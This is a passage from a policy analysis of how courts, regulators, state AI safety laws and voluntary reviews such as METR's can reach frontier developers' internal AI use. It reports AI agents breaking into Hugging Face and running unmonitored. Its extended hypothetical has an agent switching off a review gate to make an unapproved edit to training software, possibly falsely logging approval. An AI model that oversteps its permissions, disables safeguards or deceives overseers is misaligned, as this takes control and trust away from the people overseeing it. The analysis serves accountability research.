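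Federal courts also require a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for those whose reports had gone to businesses, but not for 6,332 others whose false alerts had stayed in the bureau's files. A lawsuit over an AI agent's misconduct that never left its developer's network would probably fail the same test. State courts can be less strict, but a private plaintiff suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property.

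Lawsuits and investigations can miss lapses in a company's internal practices. Anthropic disclosed two in a risk report in August 2026 that no lawsuit or investigation had uncovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the first, in which filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the second, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Neither lapse appears to have injured anyone outside the company.

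A case becomes possible if the harm reaches someone other than the developer, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California wants to go further and treat the danger itself as a harm. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". If a judge accepts that theory, the state could sue over a risky test before the agents break into anything, but it would still have to show that the test endangered the public and not just the developer.

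A misleading public claim can also support a case. California's attorney general does not have to prove that anyone lost money because of it. Investors can sue if a company used a false statement to sell them shares. As in the FTC's deception cases, a specific promise is much easier to test than a general commitment to safety.

An employee's complaint could force a company to disclose internal records even when no outsider has been hurt or misled. If the company fires an engineer for reporting an incident, the lost job is clearly an injury. To win, the engineer would usually have to show a good reason for the report, so records of what the agent did would be relevant. No such suit over a frontier developer's internal models appears to have produced records yet.

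Lawmakers can also create a duty that does not depend on an injury, and three states have done so for internal use. These laws matter most when the ordinary legal routes fail.

### An agent that turns off a safety check

Suppose a developer uses an agent to edit the software that trains its next model. A review gate blocks any edit that a second reviewer has not approved. One night the agent cannot get approval, so it turns the gate off, makes the edit and carries on. In the morning an engineer turns the gate back on and writes to a colleague, "It switched off the review gate again." Nothing has left the company's network, and no customer has noticed anything.

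A founder or donor like Musk could not base a lawsuit on this message. Few developers began as charities, and a donor to one would still need to connect the event to the misuse of a gift. But if a suit about a developer's safety mission were already under way, a request for records of failed safeguards might turn up the message.

An injured user's lawyers could obtain a message about an internal coding tool's unapproved edit to training software if the edit had changed the model that gave the user dangerous advice. They would have to trace the edit to a released product and then to a particular conversation. They would also have to know to ask for the message, since a request for "safety tests of the chatbot" would probably miss it.

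In a copyright suit, the message's usefulness as evidence would depend on the purpose of the edit. If the agent had bypassed the check to add a folder of pirated books to the training data, the message would be strong evidence, and "again" might help show that the company knew and did nothing. If the edit only made training faster, the plaintiffs would have no use for the message. In a trade-secret suit like Apple's, the message would matter if the agent had been working with a rival's files. The rival's expert might also have a copy of the message from an engineer's laptop, but a protective order would normally stop the expert from publishing it.

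FTC staff have a better chance of getting the message. Their 2026 demands reportedly cover safeguards and security incidents, so a similar demand to this developer could cover the message, depending on how the staff defined an incident. They would then need to connect it to consumers. If the developer had told business customers that no agent could change its training software without approval, the FTC could argue that it had deceived them. Without such an assurance, the staff might keep the message confidential and take no action, even if they found it alarming.

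A state attorney general could subpoena the same records and would face a similar problem. A public-nuisance claim would be particularly weak, because the agent interfered only with the company's own work. The state could use the event as one example in a larger case, as Bonta did with the disclosure about OpenAI's internal agents that Boone reported. That case was based on the attack on Hugging Face, and the other events were supporting examples.

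Two regulators and an opponent's lawyers could therefore have the message without the public ever learning of it. More probably, nobody outside the company would have it.

### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though some of SB 315's main duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

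| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, including internal use | Yes, including internal use | Yes, including internal use, from 2028 |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for staff who handle the most serious risks | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
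| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's emergency management agency |

The Illinois entries draw on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* for the framework, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* for whistleblowers, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* for enforcement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers dropped the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts of New York's law.

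The published framework is the most useful of these requirements for the hypothetical. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same requirement and also makes developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the hypothetical developer's framework had said that agents cannot edit training software without approval, the engineer's message would be evidence that the developer had broken its own rule. New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, without having to find an injured consumer.

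However, developers write their own frameworks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, has criticized Anthropic for adopting a separate compliance framework that he says contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. The states' wording allows different amounts of flexibility. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the listed subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company could probably satisfy California with a fairly general account of its practices, which would be hard to violate.

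The duty to report incidents sounds more promising but would probably not apply. New York's law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and California's definition is essentially the same:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
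- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An event that causes no deaths or injuries can still count as a catastrophe if it does more than a billion dollars in property damage. A smaller event that hurts nobody can qualify only under the definition about deception, which excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. The agent in the hypothetical turned the check off openly, so it may not have deceived anyone. If it had also falsely logged that a reviewer had approved the edit, the deception would be clear, but the developer could still conclude that one unapproved edit did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Even the Hugging Face attack would probably have to qualify as deception, since it had no reported injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars in reported damage.

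The developer makes that judgment first. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by refusing to reach a conclusion, but if nobody outside the company knows about the event, officials cannot challenge its decision.

The quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments that California requires, and that New York will require, cover more. If the developer's safety team had assessed the risk of agents disabling checks, the event might appear there. But the developer might summarize that assessment for officials in one sentence, writing that agents had sometimes bypassed internal controls and that staff had responded. It would almost certainly leave out the engineer's "again."

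The public would see even less. California exempts both incident reports and these summaries from its public records law, according to Plural Policy, and New York has a similar exemption. California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on incidents starting in January 2027, and its New York counterpart must do the same starting in January 2028. Both reports will combine the incidents and remove identifying details, so readers might learn that a model had deceived its developer but not which model or developer was involved.

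Both laws also require developers to publish a report on each new model they release. New York counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party that isn't mainly helping to develop or test it. A developer could therefore use a model internally for years without having to publish a report on it. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a developer to describe and justify such redactions as far as it safely can and to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later ask for the original.

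The engineer could report the event directly to the attorney general or to a manager with authority to fix the problem. SB 53 protects such a report if the engineer is responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and has reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who only maintains the training software may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might help if the report concerned a suspected violation of law. In New York, any member of the public can report an incident, and the form must include a question about whether it involved internal use, but the act does not protect the person who files the report.

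California's attorney general must also report each year on what employees have disclosed. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, that report must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or public safety.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond documents that developers write about themselves. The auditor will need no injury, tip or suspicion to start looking. According to LegiScan, the law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. An auditor who asked for every instance of someone or something turning off the review check might well find the engineer's message. But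 Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a compliance audit, so an auditor may have little to say about a safeguard that the developer never promised in its framework.

### Who has accused a developer of breaking SB 53

The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns a public release. In February 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the safeguards were meant to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

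OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts had found no such ability in this model, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Calvin said he saw no ambiguity in the documents. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public.

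The accusation remains unproven and is based on public documents. Its main weakness is that the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's rule meant. A similar complaint about internal use would be harder to make. The Midas Project could compare the framework with the safety report that OpenAI published alongside the model. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own engineers, it would not have had to publish that report, and the Midas Project would have had only the framework.

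No public complaint appears to accuse a developer of breaking SB 53 solely through internal use. Bonta's suit against OpenAI comes closest, since California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on the violation of another statute. But press accounts of the suit describe misleading statements, poor safeguards and a public nuisance, not a missing SB 53 report. The law is less than a year old and the state's files are closed to the public, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that developers are complying.

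### What METR saw at Anthropic

Developers sometimes voluntarily let outsiders examine their internal use of AI. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside their companies, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment could take place without any of them having harmed anyone.

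Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on how the company monitors internal use, isolates models during training and tests, and reviews a model before staff may use it. It also covers "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than the best model Anthropic had released and which the company had no plans to sell. The report addresses most of the six questions, and no lawsuit or agency has yet obtained public answers of similar breadth. But it is the company's own account, and parts are missing from the public version.

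For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly.

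Their review was fairly light, however. They worked only from the internal report and could not check it against logs, staff messages or the systems themselves, so they would probably not have known if a manager at Anthropic had left something out of both versions. Because Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any of it, the reviewers were also less independent than a witness under cross-examination. But Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, which gives the published criticism some credibility.

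In November, METR published a more thorough assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time its staff saw extensive internal data as well as the private risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

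The public and private versions of the risk report gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, since Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, readers would have been more alarmed to learn that the estimate was just under two and that the true figure was possibly over.

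METR had greater access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible concern if faster progress is the danger. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

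A protective order in a lawsuit keeps information from the public much as Anthropic's redactions do, but a judge can later unseal what the parties file, whereas nobody can appeal the redactions. A reviewer whom a company admits voluntarily also cannot question staff under oath or punish the company for withholding a record.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer Gyges (2026) argues that this makes METR a poor check on the company. Amodei had announced in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also notes that, by METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is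 hard to answer. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is weaker, because METR (2026) found in an earlier review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

Voluntary review has revealed more about ordinary internal use than the courts have. It will be least useful at the companies that most need it, because a developer with something to hide can refuse to take part.

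### The dispute over enforcement after the fact

Some legal scholars consider lawsuits a form of regulation. In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), Diego Zambrano argues that when Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce a law, discovery serves a similar purpose to an agency's subpoenas. Companies that expect an opponent to read their files have a reason to behave better, and what one case reveals can change practice across an industry. On this view, the state doesn't need to predict every danger or pay for an inspector in every laboratory.

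The copyright suits support the argument. Authors with no special authority obtained Anthropic's download records and then a $1.5 billion settlement, and no agency had done anything comparable. Discovery can also produce engineers' own words, while officials who rely on reports get what the company chose to write for them.

But Zambrano's argument depends on private plaintiffs, and the laws on internal use largely exclude them. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties. A citizen who learned that a developer had skipped a required internal review could report it but could not use either law to demand the records. The main exception is a whistleblower who has been fired, and few people are likely to risk losing their job.

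The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) helps explain why people disagree. Shavell argued that liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, but badly when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause or is likely to escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to frontier developers. Their engineers know far more about their models than any state official, which is a good argument against detailed rules. But even the richest developer could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and the hypothetical shows how easily a developer could escape a lawsuit over an internal failure.

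In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a modest injury that could easily have been a disaster, courts should award punitive damages that reflect the disaster it risked. This could make an attack like the one on Hugging Face far more expensive for the developer. It would not help with the review check, because there would be no injured person to bring a case.

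Researchers who study internal deployment mostly want checks that begin earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues recommended that developers set rules for who may use a powerful internal system and for what, and share selected information with governments. Kwon and Casper warned against relying on assessments made at a single moment, because an internal model may keep changing afterward. Their warning applies to reporting laws as well as lawsuits. A quarterly summary could describe a model that staff have since retrained and given new permissions, and an annual audit could be even more out of date.

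Lawsuits are slower still. Musk's case took 21 months to reach its main testimony on safety reviews, and most of that testimony concerned events from 2023 or earlier. If METR's estimate is roughly right, AI was already making Anthropic's research move almost twice as fast by the summer of 2026. A developer could train several generations of internal models during a legal dispute over the first one's logs. A judgment could punish the company and deter others, but it could not undo changes that an unsupervised agent had made to later models.

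The case for early checks is therefore stronger for internal use than for products, where injured users and outside testers can at least raise the alarm. But this does not mean reports can replace compulsory powers. In New York, the office that receives the confidential summaries must consider passing them to the attorney general, who could use them to decide what to subpoena. For example, if a summary said that agents had "occasionally bypassed" a control, the attorney general could subpoena the messages behind that statement.
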